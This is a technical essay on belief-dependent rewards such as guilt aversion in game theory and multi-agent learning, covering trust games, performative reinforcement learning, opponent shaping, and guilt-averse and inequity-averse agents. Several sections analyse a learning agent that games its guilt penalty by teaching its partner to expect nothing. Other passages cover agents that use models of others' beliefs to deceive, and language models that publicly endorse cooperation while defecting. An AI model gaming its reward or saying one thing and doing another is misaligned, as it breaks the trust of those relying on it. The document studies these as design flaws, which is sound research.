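Suppose that Bob plans over many rounds and knows how Ann's expectations respond to his choices. If he shares with probability p, his average utility per round once Ann's belief matches p is the 5p² − 7p + 4 worked out earlier, which is 4 if he never shares and 2 if he always does. His best policy is therefore never to share, which teaches Ann to expect nothing and lets him take the 4 dollars without guilt.

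Suppose α equals p, and Bob considers sharing slightly more often. If he takes α as given, his utility changes at a rate of 5p − 2, which is positive when p is above 0.4. But sharing more also raises Ann's expectations, which makes each remaining grab worse and lowers his utility at a rate of 5(1 − p). If he includes this effect, the overall rate is 10p − 7, which is positive only when p is above 0.7. So when p is between 0.4 and 0.7, the Bob who takes α as given learns to share more, while the Bob who includes his effect on Ann's expectations learns to share less.

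If Bob starts with p above 0.7, he may still end up sharing even when he accounts for his effect on Ann. If he improves his policy in small steps, he climbs to p = 1 and stays there with a utility of 2. To reach the utility of 4 at p = 0, he would first have to accept policies with a utility as low as 1.55.

Making Bob more sensitive to guilt, by raising θ, would not remove the incentive to lower Ann's expectations. His average utility is 4 − 2p − 2θp(1 − p). The last term is zero if he never shares, because Ann then expects nothing, and also if he always shares, because he never lets her down. Never sharing therefore gives him 4 and always sharing gives him 2, however large θ is.

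Lowering Ann's expectations takes time. If α starts at 0.8 and Bob grabs every round, each of his first seven grabs earns him less than the 2 he would get by sharing. His total takes 17 rounds to overtake what he would have earned by always sharing. With discounting, always grabbing beats always sharing only if his discount factor γ is above about 0.91.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with α in its state could therefore learn either behaviour, depending on γ. The result also depends on where the designer ends an episode. If every round is a separate episode, the algorithm gives Bob no credit for reducing the guilt from later grabs.

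The problem also arises without guilt. In a game that Battigalli and Dufwenberg adapt from the field's founding paper, Bob can act boldly or timidly, while Ann only forms an opinion of him. If α is now the probability she assigns to his being bold, his utility is 2 − α if he is bold and 3(1 − α) if he is timid. If Bob takes α as given, he is bold when α is above 0.5. But if her belief is correct and he is bold with probability p, his average utility is 3 − 4p + 2p², which falls from 3 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. If Bob took into account his effect on her belief, he would therefore try to become known as timid.

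### When Ann can opt out

Bob gains from teaching Ann to expect nothing only because she has to keep trusting him. If she instead opted out whenever p was below 0.5, he would get 1 in those cases. His utility would be 1.75 at p = 0.5, fall to 1.55 at p = 0.7 and rise to 2 at p = 1, so his best policy would be to always share. This requires θ to be above 2. His utility at p = 0.5 is 3 − θ/2, so with a lower θ he would do better to share half the time, just often enough to keep her trust.

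If Bob learns in small steps, he may still miss the best policy. Suppose he starts at p = 0.6. Sharing less often raises his utility until he reaches 0.5, but if he takes one more step down, Ann leaves. He then gets a utility of 1 whatever he plans to do, so he has no reason to change his policy, and Ann sees no more of his choices.

A Bob who takes beliefs as given can get stuck in a similar way. If α is 0.45, Ann opts out, although Bob would have shared. Her belief is wrong but she observes nothing that contradicts it, so this isn't a psychological equilibrium. Game theorists call it a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs only have to fit what the players observe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg suggest exploring a concept of this kind for learning in psychological games.

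Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, study a related idea for a single agent whose available models of the world may all be wrong. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's policy is the best one according to its model, and no other available model better fits the data that policy produces. They prove that such an equilibrium exists under several conditions, including that every policy keeps visiting every state. Ann's policy of opting out breaks this condition because it never reaches Bob's move. Their rewards also don't depend on anyone's beliefs.

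### What Ann's trust reveals

Bob could avoid some of these outcomes by inferring Ann's belief from her choice. As the first section explained, a rational Ann trusts him only if α is at least 0.5, so if she trusts him, he should raise his estimate of α and share. Game theorists call this reasoning psychological forward induction. It rules out two of the three equilibria, leaving the one in which Ann trusts Bob and he shares.

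According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg, the argument assumes that both players are rational and that each continues to believe the other is rational unless the moves so far rule it out. Each must also believe, again unless the moves rule it out, that the other reasons this way. The argument works only if θ is above 2. If Bob learns only that β is at least 0.5, grabbing could be worth as much as 4 − θ to him, and he is sure to share only if this is less than 2.

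Giving Ann more options can make the argument work at lower levels of guilt. Suppose she has 2 dollars, which she can split evenly with Bob, invest in a small project that turns them into 3 dollars, or invest in a large project that turns them into 4. If she invests, Bob either shares the proceeds evenly or takes everything. Let θ be 1.6, so that Bob shares if 1.6β is above 1.

1. The small project gives Ann 1.50 dollars if Bob shares. She could have had 1 dollar for certain, so she chooses it only if she thinks he is at least 2/3 likely to share.
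2. If she chooses it, Bob infers that β is at least 2/3. Since 1.6 × 2/3 is about 1.07, he shares.
3. Ann can work this out, so she knows that the small project would give her 1.50 dollars.
4. The large project gives her 2 dollars if Bob shares, so she chooses it only if she thinks he is at least 75% likely to share.
5. If she chooses it, Bob infers that β is at least 0.75. Since 1.6 × 0.75 is 1.2, he shares again. Ann can work this out too, so she chooses the large project.

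Without the small project, her choice of the large one would show only that β is at least 0.5. This would not be enough, since 1.6 × 0.5 is 0.8. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that with L evenly spaced projects, the argument works whenever θ is above 1 + 1/L.

To reason this way, a learning agent needs information about what Ann gave up by trusting it and a model of her as someone who acts sensibly on her beliefs. An algorithm that only records which actions earned which rewards has neither. Ann also has to reason about Bob. If she forms α by counting his past choices, she won't anticipate that her trust will change his mind.

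Training makes the inference less reliable because learning agents try random actions to find out what works. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that α is 0.8 and an 80% chance that it is 0.2. His β is 0.32, so he would grab. Late in training, Ann might trust him 90% of the time if α is 0.8 and 10% if it is 0.2. Her trust would then raise β to about 0.62, and he would share. Early in training, when she acts more randomly, those figures might be 60% and 40%. Her trust would raise β only to about 0.36, and he would still grab. If these early grabs lower her expectations, she may stop trusting him before her trust becomes informative.

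Forward induction also doesn't settle every psychological game. In the trust game with reciprocity, Ann's trust shows that β is at least 0.5, but Bob's choice depends on whether it is above 0.75. The evidence that people reason this way is limited too. *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (2016) reports an experiment in which participants played against a computer that had passed up an outside option at the start. Their choices looked consistent with forward induction, but the participants might instead have been responding to how risk-averse they thought the computer was, so the paper does not treat its results as conclusive.

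### Stable and optimal policies

Machine-learning researchers draw a similar distinction between taking the environment as given and accounting for one's effect on it. They call a prediction performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a model as performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model does better when each is judged on the data that its own use produces.

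A designer might look for a stable model by retraining repeatedly on the latest data. *Performative Prediction* proves that this converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't respond too sharply to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Even if it does, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

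Performative reinforcement learning applies these ideas to policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of using one policy in the environment that another policy has brought about. In the trust game where Ann always trusts Bob, the environment includes her expectation. If Bob shares with probability p and she has learned to expect probability q, the value is

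V(p, q) = 2p + (1 − p)(4 − 5q)

A policy p is stable if it maximises V while q stays fixed at p. The stable policies are 0, 0.4 and 1, which are also Bob's sharing probabilities in the game's psychological equilibria. They match because the definitions of stability and equilibrium both hold beliefs fixed while considering a different policy. Mandal (2026) writes in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that the alternative policy "does not receive its own performative effect". The optimal policy maximises V(p, p), which gives p = 0.

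The optimal policy is stable here, but it isn't always. In the earlier example with θ at 0.8, sharing half the time was optimal for the coordinator but not stable.

According to Chen and Huang, all earlier work on performative reinforcement learning looked for stable policies. Their algorithm is the first proven to reach an optimal policy in polynomial time. It tries slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and uses the results to estimate how to change the policy. If Ann always trusts in the trust game, the algorithm could compare p = 0.59, worth 1.61, with p = 0.61, worth 1.59, and adjust Bob's policy so that he shares less.

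Their guarantee requires the environment to respond smoothly, every state to receive enough visits, and a reward for behaving randomly to outweigh the environment's response. Without that reward, Bob's utility has peaks at both p = 0 and p = 1, and an algorithm that moves in small steps can end at the wrong one. A bonus of 2.5 times the entropy of his choice (a measure of its randomness) would leave a single peak, but he would then share about 8% of the time instead of never. If Ann can opt out, the response isn't smooth, because she leaves abruptly when p falls below 0.5.

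Mandal allows the environment to respond abruptly to the agent's policy, which can easily happen when it includes other players. A single stable policy may then not exist, so Mandal studies mixtures, in which the agent draws a policy at random at the start of each episode. If the agent's policy affects only its rewards, the results imply that a learning algorithm can find a stable mixture however sharply those rewards respond. This applies to Bob's guilt as long as Ann always trusts him. If his policy also affects what happens next, for example by making Ann leave, there may be no stable mixture. Mandal then guarantees only local stability, a weaker condition that rules out first-order gains from small policy changes.

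These results do not fully apply to Ann's expectations, because Mandal assumes that the environment responds to the policy the agent has drawn for the current episode. If Ann knows only how often Bob shares on average, she responds to the whole mixture of policies, a case Mandal sets aside.

### Agents that shape what others learn

In opponent shaping, an agent deliberately influences how other agents learn. An early method from 2018, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), updates the agent's policy by calculating how it will affect the other agent's next learning step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's limitations: it requires the other agent's learning rule, produces noisy estimates, and considers only the immediate effect. A later method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), treats the learning process as a longer game in which each move is a choice of policy,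 so the agent can plan for delayed effects.

Another method, Advantage Alignment, changes how much credit an agent gives to its actions. The formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) favours actions that benefit the other players if the game has gone better than expected for the agent so far, and actions that hurt them if it has gone worse. The other players can then learn that they do better when they treat the agent well.

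Some recent agents can influence other agents without seeing how those agents learn. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to adjust an agent's policy after each match, using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. They tested this method, called DUOS, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players get 3 if they cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. One opponent was a naive learner, which treats the other player's policy as fixed whenever it updates its own.

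At first, both players cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches of 20 rounds each, the naive learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and DUOS only 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The naive learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time. When DUOS played against a copy of itself, both came to cooperate almost all the time.

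Lee and colleagues trained each rule on only one game. The rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma also worked in two similar games. But in the Coin Game, a more complex dilemma played on a grid, DUOS behaved like an ordinary learner and lost to M-FOS. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of their tournament because their reproduction of it failed their checks.

In these experiments, rewards depend only on what happens in the game, so an agent gains from influencing another only if the other's behaviour changes. A guilt-averse agent could gain just by changing what the other agent expects. If Ann always trusts Bob, an ordinary shaper in Bob's position has nothing to gain from influencing her, but a guilt-averse one has a reason to make her expect less.

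### Is lowering expectations a mistake?

If Bob teaches Ann to expect nothing, he has followed the guilt formula correctly. It penalises him for leaving her with less than she expected, which is impossible if she expects nothing. He hasn't deceived her either, since her belief about him is true. If the designer wanted only to prevent disappointment, Bob has succeeded, except for the disappointment he caused while teaching her.

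But a designer who gives an agent guilt probably wants others to be able to rely on that agent. If Bob always grabs, Ann gets nothing in every round, yet the formula stops penalising him once she expects this. The problem is then the choice of reward, because disappointment is a poor measure of how well Bob treats her.

Researchers don't seem to have tested remedies for this in learning agents, but the trust game suggests some. The designer could give Bob no credit for changes in Ann's beliefs, for example by making each round a separate episode. This removes his incentive to lower her expectations, but he may still lower them by accident. If α starts at 0.3, he grabs because that gives him the higher immediate reward, and her expectations fall anyway. The designer would therefore also have to ensure that α starts above 0.4.

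Penalizing Bob for each drop in α is less promising, because each drop is penalized once but benefits him in every later round. Over 100 rounds starting from α = 0.8, always grabbing earns him about 160 more than always sharing. Since α falls by about 0.8, the penalty would have to be at least 200 per unit of α to cancel that gain, and a longer game would require a larger penalty.

A third remedy is to base guilt on what Ann could reasonably expect. If the formula treated any α below 0.5 as 0.5, grabbing would never be worth more than 1.5, and Bob would always share. An upper limit on α could also be useful, because if Ann knows how Bob's guilt works, she might gain by pretending to expect more than she does.

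People seem to make a similar distinction. Two studies used versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. In *The limits of guilt*, which had 108 dictators, gifts rose with the recipient's expectations up to a point and then fell. The paper suggests that dictators saw very high expectations as illegitimate and tended to punish recipients for them. *Facing expectations* found that many dictators were willing to meet an expectation if it expressed a reasonable hope.

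However, such limits remove some of the dependence on beliefs that guilt was meant to capture. With a lower limit of 0.5, Bob shares no matter what Ann believes, and fixed rewards of 2 for sharing and 1.5 for grabbing would produce the same behaviour. The designer also has to decide what Ann may reasonably expect, which in this game means deciding whether Bob should share.

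## How have learning agents been given such rewards?

Few researchers have trained agents on rewards that depend on what another agent expects. The earliest direct attempt seems to be *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper by Dung Nguyen and colleagues. It adds Battigalli and Dufwenberg's guilt formula to the agents' rewards. The formula depends on what the other player expected, so each agent also has a theory of mind, a model of what other agents believe, want or intend.

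### A guilt-averse learning agent

Nguyen and colleagues tested their agents on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. It takes both of them to catch the stag, but either can catch a hare alone. In one of their versions, the payoffs are:

| | Ann hunts stag | Ann hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Bob hunts stag | 40 each | Bob 0, Ann 30 |
| Bob hunts hare | Bob 30, Ann 0 | 20 each |

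Without guilt, the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Hunting stag together gives a higher reward, but hunting hare is safer because its reward is always at least 20. Stag is the better choice for Bob only if Ann hunts it more than two-thirds of the time, so agents that start out hunting hare tend to keep hunting it.

The agents classify whole policies as cooperative (here, hunting stag) or uncooperative (hunting hare). Bob's first-order belief, x, is the probability he gives to Ann's policy being cooperative. His second-order belief, y, is his estimate of the probability she gives to his policy being cooperative. The paper calls these beliefs zero-order and first-order, respectively. Bob also has a confidence, c, which measures how well he has been predicting her on a scale from 0 to 1.

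After each episode, Bob does the following:

1. He finds out whether each of their policies was cooperative.
2. He predicts Ann's policy by assuming that she cares only about her own payoff and that her belief about him is y. Stag would pay her 40y on average and hare 20 + 10y, so he predicts stag only if y is above 2/3.
3. He moves c a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if the prediction was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong.
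4. He moves x a fraction c of the way towards his prediction, and y a fraction c of the way towards what he actually did.
5. He calculates the payoff he thinks Ann expected: φ = 40xy + 30(1 − x)y + 20(1 − x)(1 − y).
6. He subtracts his guilt from his own payoff, which gives a reward of (Bob's payoff) − θ × max{0, φ − Ann's payoff}.
7. He uses this reward to update his estimates of how good his actions were.

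In the simple game above, the agent stores one estimated value for each action. In more complex environments, it uses neural networks trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps.

This reward depends on beliefs, but Bob calculates x and y by a fixed rule from past policies that both agents can see. As with the running average in the repeated trust game, a designer could make the reward Markov by adding x, y and c to the state. The agent in the simple game doesn't have them in its state, so the values it is trying to learn keep shifting as its beliefs change.

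In the equations as printed, Ann's action affects x only by changing c. Because of step 4, if Bob keeps wrongly predicting that she will hunt hare, c falls towards zero and both of his beliefs stop changing, even though she hunts stag every time.

### When guilt removes the bad equilibrium

Nguyen and colleagues prove that when φ and θ are both large enough, guilt can leave mutual stag hunting as the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The calculations below apply their formulas to the payoffs above and are not in the paper.

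Suppose both of Bob's beliefs equal p. The payoff he thinks Ann expected is then

φ = 40p² + 30p(1 − p) + 20(1 − p)² = 30p² − 10p + 20

If both hunt hare, Ann gets 20, so Bob feels guilty only if φ is above 20, which requires p to be above 1/3. At p = 0.5, φ is 22.5, and hunting hare is worth 20 − 2.5θ to him. If he switched to stag while she hunted hare, he would get 0 but feel no guilt, because she would get 30. He therefore prefers to switch if θ is above 8.

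| p | Payoff Bob thinks Ann expected | θ that removes the bad equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.2 | None |
| 0.4 | 20.8 | Above 25 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | Above 8 |
| 0.8 | 31.2 | Above 2 |

This result is limited because the proof holds φ fixed, whereas beliefs in a psychological equilibrium must be correct. Two agents that always hunt hare would each expect 20 and get 20, so guilt would not reduce either agent's reward, and neither would gain by hunting stag alone. Mutual hare hunting is therefore still a psychological equilibrium, however large θ is. Guilt can help agents avoid it only during learning, while their expectations are still high. Similarly, in the repeated trust game, Bob learned to share only if Ann's expectations started high enough.

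The threshold of 1/3 also depends on Bob averaging over both of Ann's possible policies, even though he has just found out which one she followed. If she hunted hare, she expected 20 + 10y, which is more than 20 for any positive y, so Bob would feel some guilt if he took her choice into account. At y = 0.5 she expected 25, so a θ above 4 would make him switch.

### Results of the experiments

In the first experiment, pairs of agents played the game above for 500 steps with θ set to 200, meaning Bob would give up 200 points to spare Ann one point of disappointment. Nguyen and colleagues varied how likely each agent was to cooperate at the start, and compared the agents with a baseline of guilt-averse agents that never updated y. The agents that updated y were more likely to end up cooperating, especially when both started out unlikely to cooperate.

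This may seem surprising, since with θ at 200 guilt removes the bad equilibrium only if p is above about 0.34. The guilt Bob feels when he hunts hare and Ann hunts stag may explain this. If p is 0.2, he thinks she expected 19.2, and she gets nothing, so his guilt is 200 × 19.2 = 3,840. Even if she tries stag only one time in a hundred, guilt lowers his reward for hunting hare by about 38 points per step on average, which is more than the 20 he usually gets for it. The result may therefore depend on the very high θ as well as on the theory of mind.

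The second experiment matched agents at random within groups for 5,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1 instead of 40, 30, 20 and 0. It compared guilt-averse agents with "Pavlov" agents, which become more likely to hunt stag after both players make the same choice and less likely after they make different choices. Groups of guilt-averse agents earned more than groups of Pavlov agents. In small groups, replacing one Pavlov agent with a guilt-averse agent also raised earnings. Agents with a theory of mind but no guilt converged much more slowly in large groups and earned less than the guilt-averse agents.

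The third experiment put two agents on a four-by-four grid with a moving stag and two stationary hares. Catching the stag together paid 4 each. If both caught hares at the same time, they got 2 each, and an agent that caught one alone got 3 while the other got nothing. The experiment compared four kinds of agent:

| Agent | Starting near the stag | Starting near the hares |
|---|---|---|
| No social reward | Didn't learn to cooperate | Learned to hunt hares very early |
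| Inequity-averse | Cooperated about as well as the guilt-averse agents | Learned to cooperate, but more slowly than the guilt-averse agents |
| Guilt-averse, y never updated | Cooperated | Learned faster than the inequity-averse agents |
| Guilt-averse, y updated | Cooperated | Learned fastest |

An inequity-averse agent loses reward when it earns more or less than others, regardless of what the others expected. Modelling beliefs therefore gave no clear advantage when the agents started near the stag. It made learning faster when they started near the hares, although the inequity-averse agents also learned to cooperate.

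The last experiments used Island, an environment in which two agents can collect treasures worth 10 each or attack a beast worth 300. The beast fights back, so attacking it together is faster and safer. A larger version has four agents. Nguyen and colleagues added guilt and theory of mind to an existing agent designed to explore by influencing others. With these additions, agents learned sooner to attack the beast together, and the team performed better in both versions. But the only baseline was the same agent without the additions, so the experiments don't show whether beliefs mattered or whether any reward for helping the team would have worked as well.

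### What the designer has to supply

The design avoids most of the difficulty of inferring beliefs by giving the agents information they would normally lack. At the end of each episode, each agent finds out whether the other's policy was cooperative. In the simple game this is obvious from the action, but in richer environments the designer has to invent a test. On Island, a policy counts as cooperative if the agent attacked the beast at least once, so an agent that attacks once and then leaves to collect treasure still counts as cooperative.

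To calculate φ, Bob must also know what Ann earns under each combination of policies. Each belief covers only two kinds of policy, so he can't represent the possibility that Ann expects him to help for a while and then leave. He also predicts her behaviour as if she cared only about her own payoff, although in most of the experiments she is as averse to guilt as he is.

The algorithm also departs from the theory by updating Bob's beliefs after the episode and only then calculating his guilt. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, Ann's disappointment depends on what she expected at the start of the game. But by the time the algorithm calculates Bob's guilt, y has already moved towards what he did.

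Using the updated beliefs in the formula can change Bob's guilt a lot. Suppose x and y are both 0.5 at the start, and both agents hunt hare. By the original beliefs, Ann expected 22.5 and got 20, so with θ at 200 Bob's guilt is 500. Suppose his confidence is 0.5 after step 3. Since y is below 2/3, he predicted that she would hunt hare, so x falls to 0.25. He hunted hare himself, so y also falls to 0.25. The payoff he thinks she expected is now about 19.4, which is less than she got, so his guilt is zero. At a confidence of 0.1, the shortfall would fall only from 2.5 to about 1.6. The faster Bob revises his beliefs, the less guilt he feels. A designer could fix this by storing x and y before the episode and using the stored values in the formula.

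### Reward shaping

Nguyen and colleagues describe the guilt penalty as reward shaping, which usually means adding rewards to help an agent learn faster. In the best-known form, potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the agent moves from s to s′. An agent that gains 5 for approaching the stag loses 5 if it walks away again. Ignoring discounting, the added rewards over an episode sum to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If every final state has a potential of zero, this sum is the same for all policies, so the added rewards don't change which policy is best. They don't change the equilibria of a game with several agents either, because each agent's policies still rank in the same order.

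The guilt penalty is different because it depends on how the hunt turned out and on Bob's beliefs. It is meant to change which policies are best by making hunting hare unattractive. An agent trained this way therefore has a different objective from a selfish agent, not just a more efficient way of learning the same one, and the designer has to judge whether the new objective is good.

### Guilt without beliefs

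Researchers don't seem to have developed this approach much further. *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) discusses the guilt-averse agent as related work, but its own agents have no guilt. They learn to predict what the whole group will observe, do and earn, and use these predictions to practise in simulated interactions. Other recent systems have a variable or penalty called guilt that doesn't depend on what another agent believes.

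Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, wanted to set the strength of guilt from human data instead of choosing it by hand. In the dataset they used, 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. This gave a weight of 1.118, which they used to penalise learning agents.

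The penalty is the weight times the amount by which the partner's payoff falls short of the lottery's average payoff. This is similar to Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, but with the lottery's average in place of the partner's expectation. Suppose the lottery pays 5 or 35 with equal probability. Its average is 20, so the partner falls 15 short half the time, for an average shortfall of 7.5. With a weight of 1.118, the average penalty is about 8.4, so the agent should take the lottery only if its average exceeds the safe payoff by more than that. The agent can calculate the penalty from the lottery alone, which makes it an ordinary Markov reward. The penalty would be the same whether the partner was sure the agent would play safe or sure it would gamble.

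Agents trained with the estimated weight of 1.118 chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. The rate was 39.8% with a weight of 1 and 10.1% with no penalty. But the estimated weight has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are consistent with weights from about −13 to 16 and don't establish that people felt guilt in this sense. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.44). They also trained each type of agent only once, so chance could explain why a weight of 1.118 came closer to the human rate than a weight of 1.

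*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) gives language-model agents a guilt variable that rises after unethical actions and a satisfaction variable that rises after helpful ones. In simulated survival scenarios, the system reduced unethical actions by up to 54%. Guilt here depends on the agent's own conduct, so an agent could have the same level of guilt after breaking a promise as after taking something nobody was counting on.

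### Rewards for predicting beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made others' beliefs part of the reward in another way, by paying agents to predict them. Each agent's neural network contains a layer of beliefs about the environment, such as whether a door is locked. During training, the designer compares these beliefs with the truth and corrects them. The network also predicts the beliefs of the other agents. Its total reward is

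r = r(task) − λ × (average error in predicting others' beliefs)

where λ sets how much prediction matters. The prediction error is part of the reward, and not just something the network learns to reduce, so that agents will seek out situations in which they can tell what others believe. An agent might move to where it can watch the others, or learn to communicate with them.

Oguntola and colleagues tested such rewards in a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. A team of agents earns more when a member is close to the target and an adversary is far from it. The adversary has to guess from the team's movements which landmark is the target. The agents form beliefs about which landmark is the target and about how strongly each agent's distance counts towards the reward.

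| Agents paid to predict others' beliefs | Team's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| The team | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the extra reward did better. When the team had it, the members sometimes swapped landmarks, which may have confused the adversary. The results, which Oguntola and colleagues call preliminary, come from one simple environment, with five training runs per condition and the best settings chosen for each.

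This reward depends on others' beliefs only through how accurately the agent predicts them. In the trust game, suppose Bob correctly estimates that α is 0.8 and then grabs. His prediction error is zero, so the extra reward doesn't penalise him, although he has let Ann down badly. He would get the same extra reward if α were 0.2 and he had estimated that correctly. If Bob always grabs, he may even find Ann's belief easier to predict, because it soon settles near zero. An agent can also use an accurate model of others' beliefs to deceive them, as in the game with the adversary.

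The method could still help a designer who wants to build guilt-averse agents. The guilt-averse agent in the stag hunt has to guess what its partner expects, whereas these agents can access each other's actual beliefs during training. A designer could add a belief about Bob's next action to Ann's network, read α from it, and calculate Bob's guilt directly. Outside training, Bob would have to predict α himself.

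Agents can also treat others' beliefs purely as a means of earning reward. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes agents that calculate how their actions will change an opponent's beliefs over several steps and choose actions accordingly. The reward function determines whether they encourage cooperation, hide information or cause confusion.

### Language models that know what others believe

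A designer can describe a belief-dependent motive in a language model's prompt without training the model on a reward. Few studies seem to have tried this. In the closest, *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) told three open-weight models what percentage of a community thought it good to cooperate, and asked the models to choose an action in a one-shot game.

One of the games was Snowdrift, in which either player can pay for something that benefits both. If both cooperate, each gets $2.25. If only one does, the cooperator gets $1.50 and the other gets $3. If neither does, both get nothing. A player who cares only about money should cooperate only if the other player is less than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

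When the prompt didn't explain why the community's views mattered, the models cooperated less as support for cooperation rose. In the simplest version of the prompt, cooperation collapsed at around 67% support. The models seem to have treated the percentage as the probability that the other player would cooperate, and to have taken advantage of that cooperation. When the prompt also described the user as caring about money, conforming to the community's beliefs and being consistent, cooperation generally rose with support.

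The same information about beliefs can therefore help an agent predict what others will do, or affect how much the agent values its own actions. Giving an agent this information doesn't make its reward depend on what others believe, so the designer has to specify that separately.

Even then, the models didn't always act on the motive. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns a player more, the full prompt led to substantial cooperation once support passed 50%. But when the models also had to state publicly what others should do, they endorsed cooperation and almost never cooperated themselves. Klingborg and colleagues suggest that stating the popular belief let the models conform with little sacrifice.

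This is still quite different from guilt. The percentage describes what a community thinks is good, which is closer to Bicchieri's normative expectations than to α. It is also set in the prompt and doesn't change with the model's behaviour, so a designer could write an ordinary table of payoffs for each percentage, just as for each fixed value of α.

Other studies ask language models only for first-order beliefs. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), a model plays six rounds of a trust game. It sends money to another player, who receives triple the amount and returns some of it. The prompt tells the model to explain its decision "considering your expectations about the other player's behavior". To elicit guilt, a prompt would have to ask the player returning the money what it thinks the sender expected to get back.

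### Inequity aversion

Most designers of cooperative agents have avoided beliefs and used rewards based on outcomes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With N agents, agent i receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − d/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max{0, eⱼ − eᵢ} − w/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max{0, eᵢ − eⱼ}

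Here eᵢ is a running total of agent i's rewards in which older rewards count for progressively less, d is how much the agent dislikes being behind, and w is how much it dislikes being ahead. The running total matters because agents earn rewards at different times. An agent that eats an apple now is not necessarily better off than one that ate several a moment ago.

Agents that disliked being ahead were more willing to do unrewarded work for the group. In groups of five, two agents consistently cleaned up waste, which gave the group a large total reward, but this required enough agents to share the dislike. Agents that disliked being behind punished those who took too much, and even a few such agents could sustain cooperation. Hughes and colleagues also found that delaying the penalty for being ahead removed its benefit, which suggests that the penalty works partly by giving agents an early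 signal that an action will have bad consequences later.

The formula requires each agent to know what the others earn. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement by having each agent learn a model of its own rewards and use it to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. If eating an apple is worth 1 to Bob, he assumes it is worth 1 to Ann. In two of three test games, the best of these agents did as well as agents that could see the true rewards. In the third, a game about not overharvesting apples, agents that could see the true rewards earned the highest total. The method works best when everyone values the same things. It estimates what Ann received, not what she expected to receive.

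Economists sometimes call w a guilt parameter. *LLM economicus?* (2024), for example, fits Fehr and Schmidt's formula to language models' choices in an ultimatum game and reports that they have higher "guilt" than humans. The parameter measures how much the models dislike having more than the other player, not whether they mind disappointing someone.

In the trust game, grabbing leaves Bob 4 dollars ahead of Ann. It is worth 4 − 4w to an inequity-averse Bob, while sharing is worth 2, so he shares if w is above 0.5. Ann's expectations have no effect:

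| | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-averse Bob, θ = 2.5 | Grabs | Shares |
| Inequity-averse Bob, w = 0.6 | Shares | Shares |
| Inequity-averse Bob, w = 0.4 | Grabs | Grabs |

An inequity-averse agent's reward is therefore the same whether Ann is counting on the money or no longer expects it, and whether Bob promised to share or said nothing. This helps the designer because Bob gains nothing by lowering Ann's expectations.

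The stag hunt is a poor test for telling the two motives apart. Hunting stag together gives both players the most money, gives them equal amounts, and disappoints nobody, so guilt, inequity aversion and simple concern for the other player's payoff can all favour it. For instance, if Bob has a w of 1 and doesn't mind being behind, he prefers stag when Ann is more than one-third likely to hunt it. If he cares only about his own payoff, that threshold is two-thirds. A better test would keep the payoffs the same and change only what the other agent expects, as in the two columns of the table above. None of the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues does this.

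### Norms learned from punishment

Another way to avoid modelling beliefs is to learn from how a group reacts. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that does this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. The agent can see every occasion on which one agent punishes another, and it uses these to train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. It also has a built-in motivation to punish what the group disapproves of. Social norms emerged in groups containing such agents, and the paper examines when these norms helped the group.

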